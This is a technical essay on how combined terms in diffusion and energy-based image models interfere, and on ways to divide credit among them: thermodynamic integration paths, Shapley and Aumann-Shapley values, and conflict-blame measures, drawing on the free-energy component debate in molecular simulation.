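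Terms that read separate patches can still interfere if the patches aren't independent in the background. Suppose two on-off pixels are equal in 90% of background images, with on and off equally common. One term multiplies the probability by 9 if the first pixel is on, and another multiplies it by 9 if the second pixel is off. Each term reads only its own pixel. With the first term alone, the first pixel is on 90% of the time. Adding the second term lowers this to 66%, because the first pixel tends to be off when the second is off. If the pixels were independent in the background, the figure would stay at 90%.

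For the same reason, Bradley and colleagues warn against relying on the angle between terms. When Factorized Conditionals hold, the terms' score differences from the background are orthogonal, but they can also be orthogonal when Factorized Conditionals fail. A large overlap therefore reveals a problem, but an auditor who finds none still has to check the background.

### Three backgrounds for the same scenes

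Bradley and colleagues then tried to place up to nine objects in CLEVR scenes, with three sets of models.

- **Empty background.** Each model had learned from scenes with one object at a fixed place, and the background model from empty scenes. The combination worked for several objects and then got worse, which they attribute to objects that cast shadows on each other or overlap.
- **One-object background.** The models for the nine places were the same, but the background model had learned from scenes with one object at a random place. This is the Bayes composition, and it failed entirely. Asking for many objects often produced none.
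- **Cluttered background.** Each model had learned from scenes with one object at its own place and up to four others anywhere, and the background model from scenes with one to five objects anywhere. The combination could place more than five objects, with visible flaws when there were many.

They judged these results from sample images and report no success rates, but the difference between the first two set-ups is large enough to be clear without them. Only the background changed between those set-ups, yet a term that reliably added an object in one failed to add it in the other. A statement such as "this term puts an object in the corner" is therefore incomplete unless it names the background.

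The third set-up explains why the Bayes composition often works in practice, including in Liu and colleagues' position test, whose training scenes also held one to five objects. In a cluttered scene, knowing that one place is occupied does little to predict the rest, so the general model is close to a background with independent patches. For a simplified case with $n$ places, each occupied with probability $q$, Bradley and colleagues calculate that the average squared relative difference between the two distributions is $(1-q)/(nq)$, which shrinks as places are added. For nine places and $q=0.3$ it is still 0.26, so the approximation is rough at the size of their experiment.

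### Colours, animals and hats

A term can control a colour channel instead of a region of the image. In another CLEVR experiment, Bradley and colleagues combined models of objects in different colours on a grey background. Yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. Computers store colour as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow objects have about as much red and green as the grey background but much less blue, so the yellow term acts almost entirely on the blue channel. Blue, cyan and magenta objects have about as much blue as the background, so their terms have little effect on that channel and don't interfere with the yellow term.

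A style like "oil painting" doesn't correspond to a fixed set of pixels or channels. Bradley and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to any features that a smooth, reversible transformation could compute from the image. If the models satisfy Factorized Conditionals in terms of those features, the combined distribution is also correct in terms of them, even if the transformation is unknown.

The proof relies on the ratio $p_i/p_b$ staying the same when an image is converted to other coordinates. The conversion multiplies every probability density by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio but not in a simple product. This also matters for credit, because storing brightness on a different scale can change a plain term's contribution to a comparison between two images, but not the contribution of a term measured against a background.

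This result assigns each term its own feature but doesn't identify that feature. It also applies only to the combined distribution, which a sampler may be unable to reach. Unless the transformation only rotates or reflects the space of images, adding noise to pixels mixes the features, so the noisy models no longer combine correctly.

An experiment with coloured squares shows how badly combined models can interfere. Each model had learned from images of one square in one of four places. Combining the red and blue models correctly gave a red square and a blue one, since the two colours use different channels. Combining the red and yellow models only ever gave a single yellow square. Yellow is red plus green, so these two models share the red channel.

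Bradley and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two places. The exact combined distribution puts the two squares in the same place half of the time. Adding even a little noise moves nearly all of the probability to the outputs where they coincide, because two images with red in the same place are closer together than two with red in different places. If the clusters and the noise both have a width of 0.1, each coinciding arrangement is about 500 million times as probable as each separate one under their formula. A red square on top of a yellow one would appear yellow, which fits what they saw. An auditor who removed the red term would probably see another yellow square and might conclude that the term was useless, even though it adds a visible red square half of the time in the exact distribution.

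They also combined prompts in SDXL, a large text-to-image model. Combining "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" gave a dog in a red hat. Combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse", which both determine the subject, gave a confused result. These are single examples of each kind, so they support the theory only weakly, but they agree with Liu and colleagues' results for birds and flowers.

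### Measuring the interference

None of these experiments puts a number on the interaction between two terms. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, do, using a network that can take two conditions together, one at a time, or none. Writing $s$ for the network's score, they compute

$$s(x\mid c_1,c_2)-s(x\mid c_1)-s(x\mid c_2)+s(x).$$

This is the four-way difference from the two-bulb example, computed with slopes, and it is zero everywhere if the two conditions have purely separate effects. The CoInD method adds its average squared size to the training loss.

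They tested it on coloured handwritten digits. The table shows how often the digit and the colour were both right.

| Training data | Both conditions in one request | Two terms added | Two terms added, after CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% | 99.99% |
| Some combinations rare | 99.98% | 86.10% | 99.95% |
| Some combinations missing | 33.14% | 7.40% | 52.38% |

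In the second row, the network could draw every combination when it received both conditions in one request, so its drawing ability didn't cause the 14-point drop when the terms were added. If most 4s in the training data are green, the "4" term also favours green and works against any other colour. The terms interfered because digit and colour were correlated in the training data, even though they are otherwise unrelated.

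Gaudi and colleagues also report a divergence that measures how far each model departs from independence, and accuracy falls as this divergence rises. Its values reach 2.75, above the usual maximum of 1, so only their order is informative.

The remedy worked less well on celebrity faces. The training data contained every combination of gender and smiling except smiling men. When "smiling" and "male" were combined as added terms, the ordinary model succeeded 10.6% of the time and CoInD 8.8%, though CoInD's images looked more like real smiling men. Separately trained models did best, at 24.2%, but their images were much less realistic. When Gaudi and colleagues increased the weight of the "smiling" term, the ordinary models also added long hair and earrings. Everyone who smiled in this training set was a woman, and an auditor could correctly trace the earrings to the "smiling" term.

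Combining two objects can fail even when they occupy different parts of an image, if the training data contain few examples of both together. Soiffer and colleagues also combined couches with framed paintings, which, unlike couches and coffee tables, occupy different parts of a room. When many training images showed both objects, ordinary denoising mostly combined them correctly. When few did, it often produced one without the other.

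The strongest causal evidence comes from a single model that takes several locations at once. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, proves that such a model has the patch structure described above exactly when its scores are local. This means that the score at a pixel depends only on the pixels of its own patch and on the one condition that controls the patch. Bradley trained models on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects and found the largest number of objects each could place with at least some success:

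| How the model receives locations | Ordinary network | Network forced to be local |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, every object labelled | 7 | – |
| Grid, one object labelled | 2 | 9 |
| List, every object labelled | 3 | 9 |

The model that reached seven had learned local scores without being forced to, while the other two ordinary models responded to conditions for distant places. Forcing the network to be local fixed both failures. An auditor can also check locality by changing one condition and seeing which pixels' scores change.

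SDXL fails that check. Bradley gave it a prompt that placed a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right, then blanked out one word at a time and measured the change in the score. Each word had nearly the same influence at different places in the image, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the positions the prompt specified. It would be wrong to credit the left side of such an image to the word "dog" just because the prompt puts the dog there.

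SDXL's internal features separate concepts a little better, but not cleanly. Bradley measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which 24 prompts shifted the network's activations. Prompts of the same kind, such as two animals, averaged 0.41 to 0.47. Prompts of different kinds, such as an animal and an art style, averaged 0.27 to 0.33. Separate effects would require a similarity of zero. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) also uses the similarity of feature directions to predict which combinations will fail. It compares several ways of summarising the similarities and finds that cumulative coherence is the most stable.

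Some newer methods stop adding scores when the conditions overlap. In *Improving Fine-Grained Control via Aggregation of Multiple Diffusion Models*, Yue, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that linear weighting suits independent conditions but gives poorer images when several models describe the same scene. They blend the models' partly denoised images during the early steps, then use a single model for the remaining steps. This may improve the image, but it leaves no sum of terms that could be used to credit each model's contribution.

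*From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* still allows a form of credit when experts overlap completely, because it chooses one expert for each pixel. In one test, both experts had learned the same grid puzzles and differed only in architecture. Choosing between them pixel by pixel produced exactly the right grid in 94.8% of 24,000 cases, compared with 89.5% and 85.6% for the experts alone. A map of the choices shows which expert set each pixel, much as a mixture's responsibilities would. It doesn't show why the expert produced that value, which may depend on pixels the other expert had already set.

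## Dividing credit when terms interact

When two terms interfere, part of their effect is joint. This isn't a problem when we compare two outputs, because each term's contribution is the difference between its energies for those outputs. But if we want one number for how much each term contributed to the probability of a single output, or to the share of generated faces that smile, we need a rule for dividing the joint part.

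### Why the free energy doesn't split

In a model with only two outputs that start equally likely, we add two identical terms, each giving energy 0 to the first output and 2 to the second. This makes the first output about 55 times as likely as the second. The natural logarithm of those odds is 4, and each term contributes 2.

Suppose we ask instead why the first output has a probability of 98.2% when it started at 50%. Both terms give it an energy of zero, so their energies there explain none of the rise. All of it comes from the free energy. Let $p_0$ be the distribution before we add the terms, and let $\langle\cdot\rangle_0$ be an average over it. Measured from that starting point,

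$$F=-\log\Big\langle e^{-\sum_kw_kE_k}\Big\rangle_0,\qquad \log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}=F-\sum_kw_kE_k(x).$$

In the example $F=-\log\frac{1+e^{-4}}{2}=0.675$, and multiplying 50% by $e^{0.675}$ gives 98.2%. For a face generator, $p_0$ could be a model of faces in general.

Each term alone has a free energy of 0.566, so the two sum to 1.132, far more than the 0.675 for both terms together. The free energies don't add because $e^{-E_1-E_2}$ is a product, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated. Here the factors are perfectly correlated, because both terms penalise the same output. If two terms control separate patches of an image, and the patches are independent under the background distribution, the factors are uncorrelated and the free energies add.

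### Switching the terms on gradually

Physicists calculate free energies by a method called thermodynamic integration, which also produces a share for each term. Give every term a dial $\lambda_k$ that runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), so that the energy is $\sum_k\lambda_kw_kE_k$. Differentiating $F$ with respect to one dial gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\lambda_k}=\frac{\big\langle w_kE_k\,e^{-\sum_j\lambda_jw_jE_j}\big\rangle_0}{\big\langle e^{-\sum_j\lambda_jw_jE_j}\big\rangle_0}=\langle w_kE_k\rangle_\lambda,$$

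which is the term's average energy over the outputs of the model at its current dial settings. If the dials follow a path $\lambda(t)$ from all off to all on, the total is

$$F=\sum_k\int_0^1\langle w_kE_k\rangle_{\lambda(t)}\,\frac{d\lambda_k}{dt}\,dt,$$

and each integral in the sum is one term's share.

The method also works with learned energies. *RNE* (2025) uses thermodynamic integration along a learned energy path to estimate free-energy differences with diffusion models, though this application needs only the total difference.

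The simplest path turns all the dials up together. In the example it goes like this:

| Dial setting | Probability of the penalised output | Average energy of each term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 26.9% | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 0.238 |
| 0.75 | 4.7% | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.036 |

Joining these five points with straight lines gives each term an area of 0.347. The exact figure is 0.3375, half of the total.

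If we turn the dials up one after the other, the first term's average energy falls from 1 to 0.238 as its dial goes up, and the area under that curve is 0.566. The penalised output is already rare when the second term starts, so that term's average energy falls only from 0.238 to 0.036.

| Path | Term 1 | Term 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term 1 first | 0.566 | 0.109 | 0.675 |
| Term 2 first | 0.109 | 0.566 | 0.675 |
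| Both together | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | 0.675 |

Paths that bend between these can give term 1 any share from 0.109 to 0.566. (Removing single terms from the finished model gives both terms the lower figure and leaves 0.457 unassigned.)

The shares shift because turning up one term changes the other's average energy. The rate at which it does so is

$$\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\lambda_1\partial\lambda_2}=-\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(w_1E_1,w_2E_2).$$

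If the covariance is zero at every dial setting, a term's share is the same on every path. In the example, the covariance averaged over all settings of the two dials is 0.457, exactly the gap between a term's highest and lowest share. Measuring it only in the finished model gives 0.071, which would make the overlap look small, because the finished model hardly ever produces the penalised output.

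Choosing a path gives each term a share $\phi_k$ of the free energy. Term $k$'s credit for an output's change in log-probability is then $\phi_k-w_kE_k(x)$. On the straight path, each term gets +0.3375 for the first output and −1.6625 for the second. The difference between the two credits is 2 on any path because $\phi_k$ cancels, leaving the contrast formula.

Path dependence also occurs in more realistic systems. Markthaler and Birke (2026), in *Thermodynamic Insights into the Impact of Increasing Connectivity for 2D-Lattices*, computed exact free energies for grids of spins, which are switches with lower energy when they match their neighbours. Each bond between neighbours is one term of the energy. In a grid of nine spins, they started from separate chains and added the six missing bonds as a group of two and a group of four. At low temperature, the group of two lowered the free energy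 by 0.884 per bond if added first and 1.000 if added last, because the other bonds had already lined up many of the spins. The group of four lowered it by 0.883 per bond if added first and 0.941 if added last. The total is about 5.53 in either order. Markthaler and Birke call the effect well known, and chemists had argued about it thirty years earlier.

### The dispute in molecular simulation

The energy of a simulated protein is a sum of physical terms. The main ones acting between atoms are electrostatic, for the forces between charges, and van der Waals, for short-range repulsion and weak attraction. Chemists want to know which term, or which part of the protein, accounts for the free energy of binding a drug. By the early 1990s, many were publishing such breakdowns, calculated with thermodynamic integration.

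In *Decomposition of the free energy of a system in terms of specific interactions* (1994), Mark and van Gunsteren argued against dividing free energy among individual interactions, using simulations of normal and mutated forms of the copper protein azurin. They accepted that the average energy splits into parts, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But they argued that free energy and entropy depend on every configuration the system can reach, and split only if the system consists of independent subsystems. Thermodynamic integration yields components that add up to the total, but they depend on the integration path, and no path is uniquely correct. On this view, a detailed analysis of the components is meaningless.

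Smith and van Gunsteren (1994), in *When Are Free-Energy Components Meaningful*, proposed a practical way to estimate when splitting a free energy into components is meaningful. They tested it on the difference in solvation free energy between two small molecules in water, p-cyanophenol and p-methoxyphenol. They found that the van der Waals and electrostatic terms were strongly coupled, and expected the same of most chemical and biological systems.

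Boresch, Archontis and Karplus, on the other side, accepted in *Free energy simulations* (1994) that components depend on the path, but argued that they are still meaningful and that the way they vary with the path is informative. Their test system was the change of a chloride ion into a bromide ion in water, which they analysed with an integral-equation theory of liquids to avoid the sampling problems that arise with a protein.

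The two ions have the same charge, so a path can turn one into the other by changing only the van der Waals parameters. The integration formula then attributes the entire free-energy difference to the van der Waals term. If the path instead removes the charge, resizes the atom and restores the charge, an electrostatic share appears, because water gets closer to a small ion and removing its charge takes more work. The claim that electrostatics contributes nothing therefore holds only for the first path. Comparing the electrostatic shares from the two paths shows how much the electrostatic effect depends on the ion's size.

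Boresch and Karplus (1995), in *The Meaning of Component Analysis*, recommended a path in which all parts of the energy change together in a straight line, because it treats the components symmetrically. They also reinterpreted Mark and van Gunsteren's azurin simulation, using the freedom to choose a path to study different processes.

Brady and Sharp (1995) tried to determine the size of the disputed part. They expanded the free energy as a power series and found that its leading parts belong to individual terms. Each term's part consists of its average energy and, as the first entropy correction, its mean-square fluctuation, which they said Mark and van Gunsteren had left out. Correlations between the terms' fluctuations add a coupling that belongs to no single term. In a system simple enough to sample completely, they found conditions under which a term's own part closely predicts the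 effect of removing or altering that term.

In *Path dependence of free energy components in thermodynamic integration* (1995), Zacharias and Straatsma calculated the difference in hydration free energy between ethanol and ethane and showed that its components were not unique. They concluded only that such components should be treated with care.

Archontis and Karplus did most to explain the disagreement, in *Cumulant expansion of the free energy* (1996). For two terms with weights of 1, an expansion around the starting distribution begins

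$$F\approx\langle E_1\rangle_0+\langle E_2\rangle_0-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_0(E_1)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_0(E_2)-\mathrm{Cov}_0(E_1,E_2).$$

The first four pieces each belong to one term. Everything that mixes the terms, starting with the covariance, is coupling, and paths differ only in how they divide it. A straight path splits it symmetrically to every order. Switching one term after another projects all of it onto a single component. (In the example with two outputs, the term that comes on last gets the whole −0.457.)

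Archontis and Karplus turned a neutral chlorine-sized particle into a charged bromide ion and found that the first-order pieces were usually too inaccurate to be useful, though including terms up to third order cut the error to 5% or less. Such expansions need weak terms to be accurate. In the example with two outputs, the formula above gives 0.180 when both penalties are lowered to 0.2, which is correct to three decimals. With the original penalties of 2, it gives 0 instead of 0.675.

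Both sides had the mathematics right. Mark and van Gunsteren argued that a term's share of the free energy depends on the path, and Karplus and colleagues argued that the share is a definite quantity once the path is stated. Reporting a share is therefore safe only if the path is reported with it. This approach is also harder to use outside chemistry, where there may be no physical process to suggest a path.

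### What chemists do now

In current software, users choose the path. *Free energy interactions*, part of the manual for the widely used simulation program GROMACS, explains that users can switch electrostatic, van der Waals, bonded and restraint terms at different rates. *Chloride Binding in Trimeric Coiled Coils*, from January 2026, describes the common choice of switching off an ion's electrostatic interactions and then its van der Waals interactions. The goal is to find the total binding free energy, so the order affects only how well the calculation converges.

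Researchers still commonly break energies down into parts. *Thermodynamics Properties of Leucine and Isoleucine Peptides in Water* (2025) writes the solvation free energy as an electrostatic part plus a van der Waals part. The sum is the same whatever order the terms are switched in, but the size of each part depends on that order. *Predicting Binding Affinities for the Binding Domain of Hyperpolarization-Activated Cyclic Nucleotide-Gated Channel* (March 2026) derives a figure for each residue of a protein from a simulation in 20 stages. The electrostatic terms change during the first ten stages and the van der Waals terms change during all 20. A different schedule could change the figures.

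Some researchers skip the path and work from the energies of one set of simulated structures. *Extraction, Phytochemical Profiling, and Computational Evaluation of Corymbia citriodora Essential Oil*, from September 2026, states that such a breakdown "unambiguously identified" the residues most important for binding. But one formula gives seven residues and a closely related formula gives five, and only four appear in both lists. *Network Pharmacology of Natural Products from Computational Prediction to Experimental Validation*, a review from October 2026, warns that such calculations often leave out the entropy of the molecules' changing shapes, and advises using them only to rank molecules under the same protocol.

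The theoretical question is settled, but the reporting is still uneven. An auditor of an image model can improve the reporting with little extra work by stating the path next to the shares.

### Running the model with every subset of terms

Not everyone wants to divide a free energy. The quantity of interest might be the share of faces that smile, or how often an object is in the right place. An auditor can measure any such quantity with each subset $S$ of the terms switched on, and call the result $v(S)$, counted from its value with all the terms off. Inclusion and exclusion then isolates what each group adds beyond its smaller subgroups:

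$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For a pair this is $m(\{1,2\})=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$. Adding up $m$ over all the groups gives back the full model's value.

Du and colleagues' 2020 experiment with position and colour includes three of the four runs needed to calculate the interaction between two terms, but lacks the run with neither term. Position accuracy was 98.4% with the position term, 12.8% with the colour term and 80.1% with both. If the colour term alone has no effect on position accuracy, the missing run would also give 12.8%. On that assumption, the position term alone adds 85.6 points, the colour term alone adds nothing, and the two together add 67.3, so the interaction is −18.3 points.

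An interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Here is the example with two outputs again, on three scales:

| Quantity for the first output | No terms | One term | Both terms | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds against the second output | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.457 |
| Probability | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28.0 points |

The two terms don't interact in the log-odds but overlap strongly in the probability, so a claim that two terms interact should specify the scale.

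### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value turns these measurements into one number per term. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where players form teams and then have to divide the winnings. Add the terms one at a time, record how much each one changes the measured quantity when it arrives, and average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

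*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies the method to three separate models, much as one would apply it to the terms of an energy model. The models predict how often borrowers default, how much the lender then loses, and how many borrowers repay early. Starting from the actual outcomes, the method replaces one, two or all three with the models' estimates. It then divides the error in the forecast losses among the models without relying on an arbitrary order of replacement.

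The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties:

- The shares add up to the full value (efficiency).
- Two terms that make the same difference to every subset get the same share (symmetry).
- A term that never makes a difference gets zero (dummy).
- If we add two measured quantities together, each term's shares add together too (additivity).

*PDD-SHAP* (2022) gives a theorem that shows what the average does with interactions. It divides each one equally among the terms in it:

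$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The log-odds between two outputs contain no interaction to divide, so the Shapley values equal the contributions in the contrast formula. For the free energy of the two identical terms, each term's Shapley value is $0.566-0.457/2=0.3375$, the same as its credit on the straight path.

Equal division is also the rule's main weakness. In the position experiment, with the same assumption about the missing run, the rule gives the position term 76.5 points and the colour term −9.2. A reader would think that the colour term pushes objects out of place, although by assumption it has no effect on position when used alone. The harm arises only when both terms are on, which the two shares don't show. If two terms each reduce smiles by 10 points alone but have no effect together, both get a share of zero, which hides their separate effects and the interaction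 of +20 points.

Redundant terms pose a similar problem. In the earlier example on a line with two copies of term B, each copy's Shapley value is 1.71 if term A is always on. That is fairer than the 0.43 from single removals. But dropping one copy would undo only an eighth of their joint shift, and a reader might infer from the equal Shapley values that it would undo half.

Computation also limits the method, because $n$ terms have $2^n$ subsets and each subset needs its own run of the sampler. The usual remedy is to average over a random selection of orders. For twenty terms, 100 random orders need at most 2,000 runs. As with single removals, some subsets may have no valid distribution or may produce images unlike the training data.

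### The straight path and the Aumann–Shapley value

Economists use the Aumann-Shapley method, a continuous counterpart of the Shapley value, to divide the cost of a project among people who want different amounts of it. The method increases everyone's demand in proportion and charges each person for the extra cost their own increase adds along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses it, under the name integrated gradients, to credit a neural network's prediction to the pixels of an image. When applied to dials instead of pixels, the method is thermodynamic integration along the straight path.

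*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Shapley values as averaging over discrete coalitions what path methods average over a continuous trajectory. The two often disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 3. On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so it gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs can change gives each half the credit, because the function stays at 0 until both have changed. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

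They also present the straight path as the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but this requires a further condition. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that a path can be straight when two inputs have the same start and end values and bend otherwise. The straight path is the only one left if we also require that changing an input's units or zero point never changes its share. This requirement is sensible for energy terms, since doubling a term's energy and halving its weight shouldn't affect its credit.

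*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) proves that every path gives the same shares if the function is a sum of single-input functions. For the free energy of two terms, the straight path and the Shapley value also agree if the covariance is the same at every dial setting.

They come apart when one term is stronger. Suppose that the two terms penalise the second output by 1 and 3 instead of 2 each. The total is still 4 and the free energy is still 0.675. The straight path gives the weaker term exactly a quarter of it, 0.169, while the Shapley value gives it 0.205. Now rewrite the stronger term as three separate terms that each penalise the output by 1. No probability changes, but the Shapley value of the original weak term falls to 0.169, because it is now one of four equal players. On the straight path its share was 0.169 all along.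 A modeller's decision to write a rule as one term or three can therefore change another term's Shapley value, and this is a good reason to prefer the straight path for free energies. (It doesn't protect against gauge freedom.)

The straight path is cheaper as well. Turning all the dials to $t$ multiplies the whole energy by $t$, which is the same as running the model at a temperature of $1/t$. One run at each of a few temperatures provides the average energies of all the terms at once, so five or ten runs may be enough whether the model has two terms or twenty. The same runs can divide the change in any other average. If $f$ is 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise, term $k$'s share of the change in smiles is

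$$-\int_0^1\mathrm{Cov}_t(f,w_kE_k)\,dt,$$

which adds up the earlier formula for small weight changes along the whole path. The auditor still has to check the sampler at every temperature, and a learned energy may be unreliable for the blurry or noisy images that high temperatures produce.

### Blame among conflicting rules

In *On the Measure of Conflicts*, Hunter and Konieczny (2010) divide blame for a contradiction among a set of logical statements in much the same way. In an energy model, a set of rules is contradictory if no output satisfies all of them, so the lowest total energy is above zero.

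One of Hunter and Konieczny's examples translates easily into requests to an image generator: "the object is red", "the object is a red cube" and "the object is not red". Let $v$ be 1 for a contradictory set of requests and 0 otherwise. If we assign blame by removing one request at a time, the third gets all of it, because the conflict remains when we drop either of the others. Hunter and Konieczny consider this a clear mistake and propose the Shapley value instead. They also apply it to a finer measure, the number of minimal conflicts, which are contradictory sets that stop being contradictory if we drop any member. This example has two, each pairing the third request with one of the others.

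| Request | Removal | Shapley, conflict or not | Shapley, number of minimal conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Red cube | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Not red | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

Hunter and Konieczny prove a simple formula for the figures in the last column. A statement gets $1/|M|$ for every minimal conflict $M$ that contains it, where $|M|$ is the number of statements in the conflict. The formula doesn't require going through all the subsets, but finding the minimal conflicts can be very hard. Programs that check logical formulas can often find them in practice.

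The same formula can divide credit for a digit in a Sudoku. A minimal forcing set is a minimal conflict with the assumption that the cell holds some other digit. With the clues and that assumption fixed, each forcing set of three rules gives 1/3 to each of its members. The 4 in the top left corner of the small Sudoku had two such sets, which shared the rules that exclude 1 and 3 but differed in the rule that excludes 2. Counting only those two sets, the shared rules get 2/3 each and the two alternatives get 1/3 each. The longer forcing sets would add smaller amounts. A rule's credit reflects how many ways of forcing the digit use it, but doesn't show that the two alternatives can replace each other, so the list of sets remains the better explanation.

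Hunter and Konieczny don't carry over the additivity property. They argue that adding two measures of the same inconsistency is like adding a temperature in Fahrenheit to the same temperature in Celsius. The objection also applies to energy models, where it makes little sense to add a free energy to a percentage of smiling faces. This weakens the argument for using the Shapley value here because it is unique.

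Livshits and Kimelfeld (2020) later extended the idea to databases, studying the Shapley value of inconsistency measures. *Decomposing Inconsistencies* (2025) compares several rules for deriving individual blame from a global measure, including the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally rather than all orders. In the example with red objects and a yes-or-no measure, the Banzhaf values are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, which add up to 1.25 even though there is only one contradiction to explain.

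### When to report an interaction separately

Biochemists test whether two parts of a protein depend on each other by making each mutation alone and then both together. *Double and triple thermodynamic mutant cycles*, a study of how the bacterial protein MsbA binds lipids, computes the coupling as the sum of the two separate changes in free energy minus the joint change. It reports the coupling separately instead of dividing it between the mutations. This format is worth using for energy terms too. For the two identical terms, the report would list 0.566 for either term alone, an overlap of 0.457, and 0.675 for both.

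A pair of terms should get its own line whenever the order in which they are added would change the conclusion. You can check this by computing each term's effect when it is added first and when it is added last. If the "smiling" term adds 30 points when added first and 28 when added last, one number is enough. An average would be misleading if the term added 30 points in one case and 5 in the other, because it wouldn't describe the term's effect in either.

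The interaction also has to be large relative to sampling error, which is greater for interactions than for single effects. With 1,000 images per run and success rates near 50%, each rate has a standard error of 1.6 points. A two-term interaction combines four runs and has a standard error of 3.2 points, while a three-term interaction combines eight runs and has a standard error of 4.5 points. The −18.3 points for position and colour would be distinguishable from sampling error if the assumption about the missing run is right, but an interaction of 4 points would not.

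A model with many terms has too many pairs to list. The covariances between the terms' energies, measured at each temperature along the straight path, show which pairs overlap most in the free energy. Separate runs should test those pairs. If several terms are near-copies, reporting them as a group is clearer, because the order in which they are switched on doesn't change their joint effect.
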